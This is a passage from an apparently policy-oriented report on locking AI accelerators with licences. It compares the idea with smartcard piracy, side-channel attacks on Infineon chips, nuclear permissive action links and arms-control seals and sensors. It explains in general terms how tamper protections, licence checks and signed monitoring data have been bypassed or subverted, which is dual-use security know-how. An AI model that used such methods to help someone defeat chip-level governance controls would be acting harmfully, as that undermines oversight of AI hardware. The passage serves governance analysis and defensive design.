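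Attackers often combine the three families of attack. Fault and side-channel attacks usually require detailed knowledge of the chip and its software, which an invasive attack can supply. Kömmerling and Kuhn had often seen pirates take a few cards apart in a laboratory, then use what they learned to develop an attack that took seconds, left the card intact and needed only equipment that could pass for an ordinary card reader.

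### Two attacks on Infineon chips

In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, an American security engineer, showed that he could read the secrets in a family of security chips from the German company Infineon. The family included trusted platform modules (TPMs), which store keys in personal computers. GCN's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010) reports that the chip had light sensors and a wire mesh that would disable the chip if broken. Tarnovsky got through the mesh without triggering it.

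According to GCN, the work took six months and would have cost about $200,000 commercially. Afterwards, Tarnovsky needed only six or seven hours per chip. Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, reports that the project took about nine months and that microscope time cost $350 an hour. If each further chip needed the microscope throughout, the microscope time would cost between $2,100 and $2,450 per chip. Tarnovsky told Wilson that most of the delay came from learning the method, and that "once you know what to do, it's not incredibly hard."

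*Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked* (Robertson, 2010) reports Tarnovsky's view that the technique would work on every Infineon chip of the same design, including some in satellite television equipment and Microsoft's Xbox 360. Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, and that the risk was manageable because "you are just attacking one computer." That is a fair answer for laptops, which a thief has to steal one at a time, but it is less reassuring for AI accelerators, since one owner may have 20,000 in the same building. At seven hours each, opening them all would take 140,000 hours, or about 70 people working for a year, which a state could afford. This is only a rough guide to scale, because a modern accelerator is built very differently from a 2010 security chip.

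A later Infineon family had a flaw that an attacker could exploit with much less equipment. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, extracted a private key from a YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to log in to online accounts. The attacker has to open the device's plastic case and record the chip's electromagnetic emissions, which takes a few minutes. Computing the key from the recordings took about 24 hours, but Roche thought more engineering could reduce this to less than one hour. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey, Roche used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but was confident that the cheaper oscilloscope in the basic equipment would have been enough. In 2021, Roche's company, NinjaLab, had attacked an older chip from another manufacturer, NXP, but that attack needed about ten hours of access.

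The leak came from how Infineon's software computed signatures. Each signature uses a new secret number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the device's private key. The duration of one step in the computation varied slightly with the number. Infineon had tried to disguise the number, but the timing still revealed enough to recover it.

The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, while chips containing it passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the two most demanding levels of vulnerability testing. Many of these evaluations covered successive versions of the same chips, so the laboratories probably did not search from scratch each time. Even so, this is strong evidence that a certificate cannot rule out a cheap attack on the root of trust.

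Roche's project took two years. Part of the solution was to practise with known keys on an inexpensive programmable card that had a similar chip. YubiKey owners gain nothing by copying their own keys, unlike the owner of an AI chip that has to pass location checks.

Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, switched new devices to its own software in May 2024, and Infineon had a working fix by July. Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks* says the flaw cannot be fixed in the affected devices, so the remedy is to replace them. Other attackers do not have to repeat Roche's two years of work, because the published account is very detailed. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group began reproducing the attack on request in late 2024.

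### Pay television and Black Sunday

Pay television is the closest precedent for hardware that enforces a rule against its holder. Anderson observed in a talk that people use tamper resistance precisely where there is mutual mistrust. He contrasted phone users, who have no real motive to break into their own SIMs, with television subscribers, who can get free channels by altering their cards.

A satellite sends the same encrypted signal to every home, and the card determines which channels the receiver unlocks. Anderson and Kuhn describe early cards that started with every channel enabled, so the broadcaster had to send signals to turn off the ones a subscriber had not paid for. Subscribers found simple ways to stop those signals from changing the card, which let them cancel their subscriptions and keep watching. The expiring licences that O'Gara and colleagues propose for AI chips avoid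 this weakness.

From about 1994, pirates reverse engineered almost every type of smartcard processor used in European pay television, and later in American and Asian systems. They sold copies that unlocked the channels without payment to the broadcaster.

The best-documented contest involved DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster. According to The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001), much of the piracy was driven by well-funded research in Canada, where DirecTV had no licence to operate and selling hacked cards was not a crime. Pirates mainly targeted the "H" card, which came with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999. As the tools became cheaper and the methods spread online, ordinary customers could buy a reprogrammed H card or alter their own.

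DirecTV could reprogram cards through its satellite signal, and the two sides spent four years responding to each other:

1. DirecTV broadcast a program that looked for pirate software on the cards and damaged it.
2. Pirates made their cards read-only after altering them, so that the program could not get in.
3. DirecTV sent a few bytes of new data to every H card and reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card without them. Pirates had to add the bytes by hand or make their cards writable again.
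4. By November 2000 DirecTV had made 63 of these updates. Pirates realised that the pieces formed a program that could permanently disable their cards.
5. On Sunday 21 January 2001 DirecTV activated it. It wrote an endless loop into a part of the memory that nobody could change again.

Pirates called the day Black Sunday. Estimates of the damage range from thousands of cards in The Register to hundreds of thousands in the Los Angeles Business Journal. Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* repeats an estimate of 100,000, or 98% of the pirates' access. It also cites a *Wired* article in which Tarnovsky, who later broke the Infineon chip, took credit for the countermeasure.

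DirecTV succeeded because its cards worked only with a satellite signal and receiver software that it could change. Pirates could read the updates as they arrived and guess their purpose, but could not refuse them and keep watching. An AI accelerator needs no such signal unless its designers make it depend on one, for example by requiring regular licences.

DirecTV's success did not last. The Register reported that the attack had not affected pirates who used a personal computer to imitate a card. Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* describes a programmer already working on a similar method for people who had lost their access. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* reports that dozens of websites were selling workarounds soon afterwards. Hacked versions of the next card, the "HU", had also begun to appear. A DirecTV spokesman called such countermeasures "a short-term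 solution."

DirecTV then replaced the cards. Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* reports that the company planned to send more than 15 million fourth-generation cards to more than 10 million customers over six months. DirecTV also took over the design work from its supplier, NDS. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas recorded in a piracy case that DirecTV issued H cards until October 2002 and HU cards until April 2004.

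DirecTV also used the law. In an undercover operation that ended in June 1999, US customs agents sold more than 3,500 pirate cards, which DirecTV disabled remotely the following month, according to the Department of Justice. The company also sued people who had bought smartcard equipment, some of whom used it for legitimate purposes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *DirecTV to Narrow Anti-Piracy Campaign* (2004) reports that, after talks with the digital rights group and a Stanford law clinic, DirecTV promised to stop suing people merely for possessing the equipment.

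### The cost of a class break

Anderson and Kuhn showed a draft of their 1996 paper to a senior agency official, who agreed that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable and motivated opponent. A designer can at most make the attack slower and more expensive. Whether the expense is high enough depends heavily on how many devices the attacker wants to break.

Suppose the first break costs *F*, which covers the research and any devices destroyed along the way, and each further device costs *m* in labour, materials and machine time. Breaking *n* devices then costs about *F* + *nm*. If each broken device is worth *v* to the attacker, the total value is *nv*. The attack pays when *nv* is greater than *F* + *nm*, or, provided *v* is greater than *m*, when

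*n* > *F* / (*v* − *m*).

If *m* is greater than *v*, the attack is never profitable, however many devices the attacker has. If *m* is close to zero, the attack is a pure class break, and anyone with enough devices will recover the cost of the research.

The table applies this to a state with 20,000 accelerators that wants to remove a licence check. All the figures are invented.

| Case | *F* | *m* | *v* | Devices needed to break even | Net gain on 20,000 |
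|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20 million | $2,000 | $10,000 | 2,500 | $140 million |
| Research costs twice as much | $40 million | $2,000 | $10,000 | 5,000 | $120 million |
| Each chip takes more work | $20 million | $9,000 | $10,000 | 20,000 | None |
| The break works for a quarter as long | $20 million | $2,000 | $2,500 | 40,000 | Loss of $10 million |

Doubling the research cost barely discourages an attacker who plans to alter 20,000 chips. Adding $1,000 to the cost of altering each chip would have the same effect as adding $20 million to the research cost. Designers therefore have good reason to concentrate on making every chip laborious to alter, even if a determined laboratory will eventually succeed with the first.

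Pay-television pirates had to keep *m* very low. The Kansas court recorded that one pirate card gave access to over a million dollars' worth of programming a year, though hardly anyone would have paid that much. The Department of Justice put the black-market price of a card in 1999 at about $325 to $425. At that price, pirates would have lost money by spending more than $2,000 of microscope time on every card, so they needed the laboratory work to produce a method they could repeat cheaply. An accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars could justify that expense for each chip.

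Giving each card a unique key is one way to raise *m*. If every card contains the same secret, a pirate who breaks one card can make any number of copies, and *m* falls to roughly the price of a blank card. With unique keys, all the copies of a broken card share one identity, and once the issuer notices and blocks it, the pirate has to break another card. Anderson and Kuhn therefore advised designers to ensure that a system survives the loss of a moderate number of devices.

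Unique keys are less useful against an attack that does not depend on the key. Each H card had its own identification number, but pirates could still apply the same software change to all of them. Similarly, a separate key in every accelerator would make it harder to impersonate many chips, but would not stop an attack that makes each chip skip its licence check.

*Renewability*, the ability to replace or update the protection after a break, works mainly by shortening the period in which the break is useful, which reduces *v*. Attackers must also spend a new *F* on each redesigned generation. In 1996 the electronic cash company Mondex was planning to introduce new card chips every two years, according to a newspaper report that Z.B. (1996) reposted to a mailing list. Pay-television companies could change keys every few weeks and replace the cards every few years.

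Replacing cards suited pay television because the card was a cheap part, separate from the receiver, and an old card became worthless when the broadcaster stopped supporting it. An AI accelerator is the expensive part, and an old one still works. If a state defeats the protections on one generation of chips, a better design protects only chips not yet sold. The state can keep using the compromised ones until they wear out or become too slow to be worth running.

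## Permissive action links on nuclear weapons

A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bank modules and pay-television cards protect secrets that an attacker wants to extract, whereas a PAL controls whether the weapon will work, which is closer to what a licence on an AI accelerator would do. Most technical details of PALs are still classified, but official documents and published histories explain their general principles and why the United States wanted them.

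### Weapons in allied hands

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons in several NATO countries, some of them on allied aircraft. American troops were supposed to keep control of the weapons until the president released them. Late that year, members of a congressional committee toured the sites with Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, recounts Agnew's memory of an airbase where a young US soldier was guarding German fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear weapons. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out and started to take off without orders. The soldier was unsure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

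Sandia National Laboratories, the US laboratory that engineered the locks, dates the first PAL to 1960 in *1960s*, a timeline of its work. President Kennedy took up the idea soon after entering office. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, he wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law". He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more of these weapons until there were plans to fit them with PALs.

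The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), known as NSAM 160, committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those held by US forces. Kennedy based the decision on an attached memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four possible objectives in order of technical difficulty:

1. Stop a psychotic individual from using a weapon.
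2. Meet the legal and political requirements of US control.
3. Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops during a crisis or in combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the locks available in 1962 would probably be decisive against a psychotic individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. They could not fully protect a seized weapon, because that would require the weapon to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Compute governance has to deal with this last problem from the start, since a foreign power may already have the chips.

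During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey had no PALs, and the US commander there had orders to destroy them rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission. Wiesner expected a crash programme to finish the installation of PALs by August 1964, and in March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the work ahead of nearly everything else, but it took much longer. Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force, wrote in a memoir that in 1974, when two NATO members were in conflict, the Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL. Stein and Feaver (1987) found in *Assuring control of nuclear weapons* that about half the US nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks in 1981.

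Installing the locks was slow, even though the government owned every weapon and could order its own forces to cooperate. Adding locks to AI accelerators would be easier in one way, because data centres replace them every few years. A government could require the lock in new chips and wait for the old ones to wear out, but it could not control the old ones in the meantime.

### From combination locks to disabling commands

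The earliest PALs were mechanical combination locks that blocked access to something the weapon needed. Some let two people each hold half the combination, so that neither could open the lock alone. Engineers then developed coded electromechanical switches that sat inside the weapon. Crews operated these with a portable device that plugged into the weapon, and later from an aircraft's cockpit. Some of the newer switches also let crews relock a weapon or change its code.

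The early switches had four-digit codes, which allow only 10,000 combinations. Trying one every ten seconds would exhaust them in about 28 hours. Later PALs therefore limited the number of wrong attempts before the weapon locked up or disabled itself. They also used longer codes and could accept different codes for different purposes. For example, one message could unlock a whole group of weapons, while another code gave a realistic response in training without unlocking anything. An AI accelerator that checked digitally signed licences would not need to limit wrong attempts.

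*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear weapons, describes two further protections on some US weapons. The table compares them with a PAL and with similar ideas for AI accelerators.

| Protection | When it acts | Effect on the weapon | Similar idea for accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Until someone enters the right code | It stays locked | A licence the chip needs to run |
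| Command disablement | When a person activates it | Essential parts stop working, without an explosion | An off-switch |
| Active protection system | When it senses an attempt to reach critical parts | It automatically damages or destroys those parts | A tamper response that blows fuses |

Only the active protection system is a tamper response. A PAL keeps the weapon locked whether or not anyone is attacking it, so the lock does not depend on a sensor detecting an intruder.

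Command disablement depends on a person who is loyal to the government and can still reach the weapon or its controls, such as a guard at a base about to be captured. An owner of AI chips who wants to keep using them will not disable them, and can block a remote command by disconnecting them from the network. An expiring licence avoids both problems because the chips stop working unless it is renewed.

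### Putting the lock deep inside

Stein and Feaver explain that an attacker can defeat any lock, whether on a car ignition or a nuclear weapon, in two ways. The attacker can pick it, by finding or guessing the code, or bypass it, by making the machine work without it. The weapon designers recognised early that bypassing was harder to prevent.

The first PALs were attached to a weapon's existing circuits, and a knowledgeable person could have bypassed them fairly easily. Designers later put the lock deep inside the weapon, so that bypassing it would mean taking the weapon apart and rebuilding it.

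From 1961 the Livermore weapons laboratory worked on a further protection. According to Stein and Feaver, its scientists sought to make the weapon unusable if someone interfered with the lock, rather than to make the lock indestructible, and by 1964 they had shown that this approach could work. In later PALs, an attempted bypass or too many wrong codes would disable the weapon until a weapons plant had reassembled it.

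An AI accelerator whose licence check sits in a separate component on the circuit board has the same weakness as the first PALs, since the owner might replace that component. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes building thousands of independent security blocks into each accelerator. To guard against rebuilding, O'Gara and colleagues suggest having the separate pieces of silicon for computing and memory in an accelerator package check one another's identity and work only in their original combination. An attacker then could not simply move the valuable pieces into an unlocked package.

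A nuclear weapon is still harder to rebuild than a chip. A weapon works only if its parts act together precisely, so limited damage can make it useless. Accelerators tolerate damage much better, and manufacturers routinely sell chips with faulty sections switched off. The owner of an accelerator can also alter it, run a program, and see within minutes whether the change worked, whereas a thief with a single stolen weapon could not test the rebuilt weapon without detonating it.

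Repairs are also easier to control for nuclear weapons than for AI chips. A disabled weapon returns to a government plant with records of who has held it. A chipmaker asked to revive a disabled accelerator would have the same problem IBM had with its erased security cards, because the owner might have modified the hardware.

It is hard to tell from public evidence how strong PALs are. Stein and Feaver reported a belief that even someone with a weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate it without the code. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), part of a safety manual, is more cautious. It describes measures that "prevent or delay unauthorized use", but mentions only delay when it describes coded locks like PALs. No thief is publicly known to have tried to defeat a PAL, and the government has not published the results of any tests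 by its own laboratories. The history of PALs supports burying the lock, but it does not show how long a buried lock would resist a state.

### Always and never

The military worried that locks might block a weapon when it was needed. Nuclear engineers call the underlying requirement "always/never". According to *Always/Never*, Sandia National Laboratories' announcement of a documentary film, policymakers wanted weapons that would always work if called upon but never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malicious intent.

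The two halves of this requirement conflict because each safeguard against misuse adds at least one way for the weapon to fail when the president has ordered its use. With a PAL, the lock can jam, the crew can mistype the code, or the message containing the code may not arrive.

In 1962, Wiesner responded to fears that locks installed in a hurry would make the weapons less reliable. He said that the equipment was simple and that people generally agreed it would not affect the weapons' inherent reliability. He accepted that a weapon would be useless if its code did not arrive from headquarters, but called this a problem of communication and management. In the simplest arrangement, any channel that could carry the order to fire could also carry the code.

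Wiesner also suggested that in an emergency the government could give the codes to the American custodians in the field, restoring the readiness they had before the locks. This would have reassured commanders, but it would also have removed most of the added protection in a crisis, even though his own list called for preventing unauthorized use by troops at such times.

Donald Cotter, a Pentagon official who had worked at Sandia, later described the same dilemma in distributing the codes. The government might lose control of the weapons if too many people held the codes, but if only a few places held them, an enemy might destroy those places first and leave the weapons locked.

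The Navy settled the conflict differently, using procedures that required most of the crew to take part. For decades it did without PALs at sea because an enemy was unlikely to capture the weapons, no foreign troops had custody of them, and communicating with submarines was difficult. Submarine crews now also need a code from outside the vessel to launch their missiles.

If the lock on an AI accelerator wrongly blocks use, the owner loses computing time and money, which is a far smaller loss than a deterrent that fails in a war. Designers can therefore give more weight to "never", the requirement that the hardware not work without authorisation. But an accelerator has to work nearly all the time, whereas a nuclear weapon has to work at most once, so a faulty lock has many more chances to interrupt an accelerator. A regulator could reduce the disruption by letting chips run for another month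 after a missed licence renewal, but this would also give an extra month to an owner who had decided to break the rules.

### The dispute over the Minuteman codes

NSAM 160 covered weapons assigned to NATO. It did not settle whether to fit PALs to Minuteman, the Air Force's intercontinental missile, kept in silos in the United States. In August 1963 the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed that decision until a feasibility report was ready. The missiles did get a coded control, but it was part of the launch equipment, not a PAL inside the warhead. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and later a nuclear policy researcher, said the Air Force had made the control useless by setting the code to eight zeros.

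Blair made the claim in a 2004 essay. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), he alleged that the Air Force worried more about obstacles to a quick launch than about an unintended one, and that its choice violated the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive. After the story spread in the press, the House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true. The military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile. Enabling a missile means preparing it to accept a launch command.

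Blair (2015) answered by quoting Air Force manuals. According to the manual in force in June 1973, the code switches on the launch panel would be set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". The missile launch checklist included a step for turning a switch to "enable", but no step for entering a different code first. Blair added that he and thousands of other former crew members could attest that the switches also stayed at zero during the firing sequence.

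According to Blair, this changed in 1977, when Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, installed new panels. Under the March 1978 manual, crews had to enter an unlock code before turning the switch, and they would receive that code only with a launch order. Blair also quotes the command's declassified history for 1977, according to which the command needed to remove the enabling code from the launch control centres to end their "independent launch capability".

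The two sides may partly have been arguing about different things. The 1973 manual also states that turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel. The zeros may have been only the resting position of the dials, while the equipment sent the missile a different, stored code. The military's denial could then be literally true. But the command's history supports Blair on the more important point, that the coded control did not technically prevent a crew from launching without authorization. Until 1977, a launch crew had everything it needed to enable its missiles, whatever the digits were.

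Strategic Air Command accepted an effective lock because the lock helped it save money. The command wanted to employ fewer crews, which meant letting one of the two officers on duty sleep. That weakened the rule that two people must watch each other whenever they are near nuclear weapons or their controls, so the command needed a technical control to compensate.

Operators of AI data centres could weaken a licensing system just as quietly. They would probably ask for licences that last for years, or for spare ones in case the network fails. Each request might be reasonable, but an accelerator with a ten-year licence is in practice unlocked, even if its cryptography is perfect. An inspector would have to check whether the chip contains a lock and also how the operator and the regulator use it.

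### Guards, time and numbers

The greatest difference between a nuclear weapon and an accelerator is who has custody. The Department of Defense surrounds its weapons with fences, sensors and armed guards. It screens the people who work on them and allows nobody access to a weapon alone. If intruders reach one, the department's forces must take "any and all actions necessary" to regain control immediately. For weapons meant for allied forces, an American unit keeps custody until it receives a valid order to release them.

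A PAL therefore only has to delay a thief until soldiers recover the weapon. An AI accelerator is already in its owner's possession, and nobody is coming to recover it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* calls direct physical control of data centres the most straightforward form of governance, but notes that economic and strategic interests often put chips in places with little oversight. Countries could agree by treaty to station foreign guards or inspectors in their data centres. Without them, the accelerator's lock has to withstand attacks that soldiers would interrupt if the target were a nuclear weapon.

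Locks on accelerators don't have to hold as long as locks on warheads, because accelerators have a short useful life, while a stolen warhead could still be dangerous decades later.

Chipmakers also now sell millions of AI accelerators a year, whereas the US nuclear stockpile peaked at about 31,000 weapons in 1967. With so many chips available, a state can sacrifice some to study the lock, which makes it harder to keep secure. The United States has kept the details of PALs secret from most of the world, although it offered to share the technology with other nuclear powers and approached the Soviet Union as early as 1971. Makers of a mass-market chip have to assume that a rival will cut it open, so its security cannot depend on a secret design.

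On the other hand, a single failure matters far less for AI chips than for nuclear weapons, where one unlocked weapon could destroy a city. An unlocked accelerator adds almost nothing to a large training run, so the failure stays minor unless the unlocking method is a class break.

### Upkeep and heat

Locks on weapons also need maintenance. The Air Force periodically changes the codes on its Minuteman missiles, and for a long time crews had to visit every silo to do it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes*, a member of one maintenance team said a visit could take up to 20 hours. Visits also required extra guards. In August 2024, MilitarySpot's *ICBM Launch Codes Changed Remotely* reported the first remote code change across the entire Twentieth Air Force, which operates the missiles. These are launch codes, not PAL codes, but they show how much work updating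 a coded control can take. Accelerators are much easier to supply with codes, since most are connected to a network and could receive a new licence in seconds.

Physical protection is harder to maintain on accelerators than on nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon spends nearly all its life in storage or on standby, so designers can seal it tightly. An accelerator runs hot and constantly exchanges data with other chips. The survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that cooling and high-speed connections must cross the wall of any tamper-proof enclosure. Accelerators also fail far more often than stored weapons need repair, and the technicians who replace them usually work for the owner.

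### Who holds the codes

Only the president can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons. An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command said that the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes for the Minuteman III missile to the president and the launch crews. The codes all belong to one government, though people may disagree about how much authority to delegate in a crisis.

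No single institution has the same undisputed authority over the world's AI accelerators. If the US government held the codes, it could switch off a foreign buyer's data centre during an unrelated dispute. Giving them to the chipmaker would not remove this risk, because the government could pressure the company.

NATO's arrangements offer a partial model. NATO commanders authorize an allied unit to carry out a nuclear mission, while US commanders order the American unit guarding the weapon to release it. The weapon changes hands only after both orders have arrived. Host countries also wanted a say, and the National Security Archive reports that Italy asked for "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory.

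Designers can use cryptography to build shared control into a chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for international institutions, compares multiparty control to "distributing a veto". The strength of each veto depends on how many signatures a licence needs. If five governments hold keys and all five must sign, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing. If any three signatures are enough, no government can block a licence alone, but three of them can authorise work that the other two consider dangerous. Weapon designers built the PAL to keep the final decision with the American president, so they did not have to make this choice.

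### Whether the holder wants the lock

The US military resisted PALs for a long time, even though it was part of the government that wanted them. It eventually accepted them, partly because locked weapons gave commanders more freedom. In a crisis, commanders could spread the weapons out without losing control over their use, making it harder for an enemy to destroy or capture them all.

Buyers of AI accelerators have less reason to accept a lock, since they pay for the chip and someone else decides when it may run. They might still agree if the lock gets them something they could not otherwise have. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that exporters could sell chips with limited networking to countries that would not be allowed to buy normal ones. Such a country would have a reason to keep the lock intact as long as it needed further deliveries. A country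 that can make its own accelerators, or buy unlocked ones elsewhere, would have much less to lose by breaking it.

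## Seals and monitoring stations in arms control

Equipment that checks compliance with an arms-control treaty often stands in the country being inspected. That country controls the surrounding land, the power supply and the road to the site, much as the owner of an AI chip controls the data centre. Engineers have worked since the 1970s on the risk that the country will tamper with the equipment. Much of what they built was designed to reveal tampering but not guaranteed to prevent it.

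### Seismic stations that the host could read

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Verifying a lower limit would have required instruments that could detect much smaller explosions, including ones muffled in a cavity. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), this meant placing stations 100 to 1,000 km apart, so in a country as large as the Soviet Union they had to be inside its borders. In the late 1970s, Sandia built an unattended station, the National Seismic Station, in less than 18 months.

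The monitoring country worried that the host would replace the record of an explosion with quiet data. The host worried that the station would send out more than seismic readings. Encrypting the data would have made the host's worry worse, because it could not have checked what was leaving its territory. Sandia therefore left the data readable and added proof of where it came from:

1. Seismometers in a borehole record the movement of the ground.
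2. A circuit beside them combines each one-second block of data with a secret key to compute a short authentication word.
3. The station sends out the block and the word together, and the host can read the block immediately.
4. The monitoring country uses the key to check that the word matches the block.

The package destroyed the keys if anyone tried to raise it from the borehole. A shield blocked attempts to read the keys with radiation. The circuit also changed keys periodically and held enough to last several years.

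Erasing keys works well here because the host has no other use for the station. A host that digs it up gets some seismometers, but the other side will notice that the station has stopped transmitting. The station was also far easier to seal than an AI accelerator. It used 150 watts, which two propane tanks could supply for about a year, and nobody needed to visit the borehole to replace a failed part.

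### Letting the host read without letting it forge

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, worked out the theory behind such stations. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives an example in which a station adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit message and encrypts all 64 bits together. The receiver decrypts the result and accepts it only if it ends in 16 zeros. A forger without the key can only guess, and the chance that a random guess decrypts to an acceptable message is

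2<sup>48</sup> / 2<sup>64</sup> = 2<sup>−16</sup>, or about 1 in 65,000.

The host also needs to decrypt the message to make sure it contains only what the two sides agreed. If the same key encrypts and decrypts, a host that has it can also forge messages. The monitoring country can prevent this by handing over each key only after the message has been sent, but the host then has to trust the monitoring country until the key arrives. Simmons thought the risk might be unacceptable for a long message. Using different keys for encryption and decryption removes the need for trust. The host receives the decryption key in advance and reads every message before forwarding it, but cannot forge one because only the station holds the encryption key.

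The monitoring country could still cheat, because it built the station and could have kept a copy of its key. It could then fabricate evidence of a violation, and a third country would have no way to tell. Simmons returned to this problem in his 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, where he proposed chaining together two or more authentication channels, each supplied by a different party. Each party has to trust only the part it contributed, and nobody can forge data undetectably unless all the parties collude. After nearly two decades of work, Simmons considered the technical problem solved.

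His solution assumes that the sensor measures the right thing, so cheating can only happen after the measurement is taken. That is reasonable for a seismometer, because the host cannot easily stop the ground from shaking. The assumption is much harder to justify for an accelerator that counts its own operations. The owner chooses the workload and has physical access to the counter, so the count could be wrong even if several governments had signed it.

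Later monitoring systems kept the same basic approach. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, another Sandia paper, recommends public-key methods for treaties with many members. According to slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2014), the global network that monitors for nuclear tests keeps its equipment in locked vaults or cabinets with intrusion switches. Stations report the state of these switches along with their seismic data, and analysts compare each station's signals with the rest of the network. A host that forged one station's data would also have to explain what neighbouring stations recorded. For a data centre, the nearest equivalent may be a check on its electricity use, which would be much cruder.

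Some newer designs still include tamper response. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) described cameras, door switches and motion detectors that sign and number every message, inside an enclosure that destroys the private key when it detects tampering. Another device, the "Red Box", lets the host review monitoring data and black out parts of it without making the rest less credible, according to *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (2014). AI companies would probably want something similar before letting foreign inspectors see records of their training runs.

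### Messages hidden in signatures

Simmons also found a weakness in the idea that the host can check everything that leaves. In 1978 the United States was considering a scheme to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Simmons (1998) explains in *The history of subliminal channels* that the messages needed signatures that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge. He discovered that such signatures could carry hidden information. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify any one of 1,000 silos, so even a small leak could have revealed which silos held missiles.

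The leak is possible because many signature methods allow more than one valid signature for the same message. Whoever designs the signing device can use the choice between them as a code. The host sees a correct message with a valid signature, and Simmons showed that detecting the code can be as hard as breaking the cipher.

The owner of an AI data centre would have the same reason to distrust a sealed processor supplied by a foreign government. Even if its signed reports contained only an operation count, the signatures might leak information about the model. Simmons's result means that reading the reports is not enough to rule this out. The owner also needs some control over the random numbers used to make the signatures.

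### How seals, cameras and inspections work together

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Its inspectors keep accounts of the material and visit the sites. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras to maintain what they call "continuity of knowledge".

An inspector closes a container, attaches a seal with a unique pattern and records the pattern. On the next visit, the inspector checks that the same seal is in place and intact. In the 1980s Sandia developed a version for spent nuclear fuel stored under water. A reading head sent an ultrasonic pulse into the seal, and a computer compared the echo with the recorded one. Removing the seal destroyed the pattern. In May 1988 the IAEA accepted a related system, developed with Canada, for routine use at one type of heavy water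 reactor.

A seal shows that someone opened a container, but not what happened next, so the IAEA also used cameras. In 1989 it had more than 200 units of a film system that took a picture every 20 minutes for about three months. The planned video replacement could store 26,000 pictures and authenticated the signal between the camera and the recorder, to prevent anyone from splicing in a recording of an empty room. Sandia was also finishing a small motion detector for stored containers. The detector regularly transmitted a signal that it was working, so a missing signal could also serve as a warning.

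If a seal is broken, inspectors can weigh or measure the nuclear material again to see whether any is missing. They can't check an accelerator for a forbidden training run this way, because the run removes no material. Unless the hardware or the data centre kept a trustworthy record, inspectors who found a broken seal would know that someone had opened the enclosure but not why.

Seals and tags are better suited to counting chips. Sandia developed a paint-on tag for missiles, made of clear plastic and randomly placed crystalline particles. Inspectors would photograph the tag lit from several angles and compare the reflections with earlier pictures. A copy of the tag on an undeclared missile would not match. Sandia also considered electronic tags that inspectors could read from a distance, but it still had to prevent owners from intercepting the tag's secret or moving the tag to another missile.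 A tag on an accelerator would have the same limits. It could help inspectors confirm that a declared chip was still there, but not determine what the chip had computed.

### How far to trust a seal

All this depends on whether an intact seal means that nobody has opened the container. An attacker defeats a seal by getting past it without leaving a trace that the inspector will notice, which may involve repairing the seal or replacing it with a counterfeit. Simply cutting it off does not defeat it, because the inspector can see that it has been removed.

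Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, concluded that seals and standard encryption "do not provide sufficient security" for international nuclear safeguards. They were especially concerned about electronic and physical attacks, and recommended a different approach to protecting the data. Even good cryptography gives little protection if an attacker can open the box, and the seal is unlikely to reveal the intrusion if the attacker can restore it.

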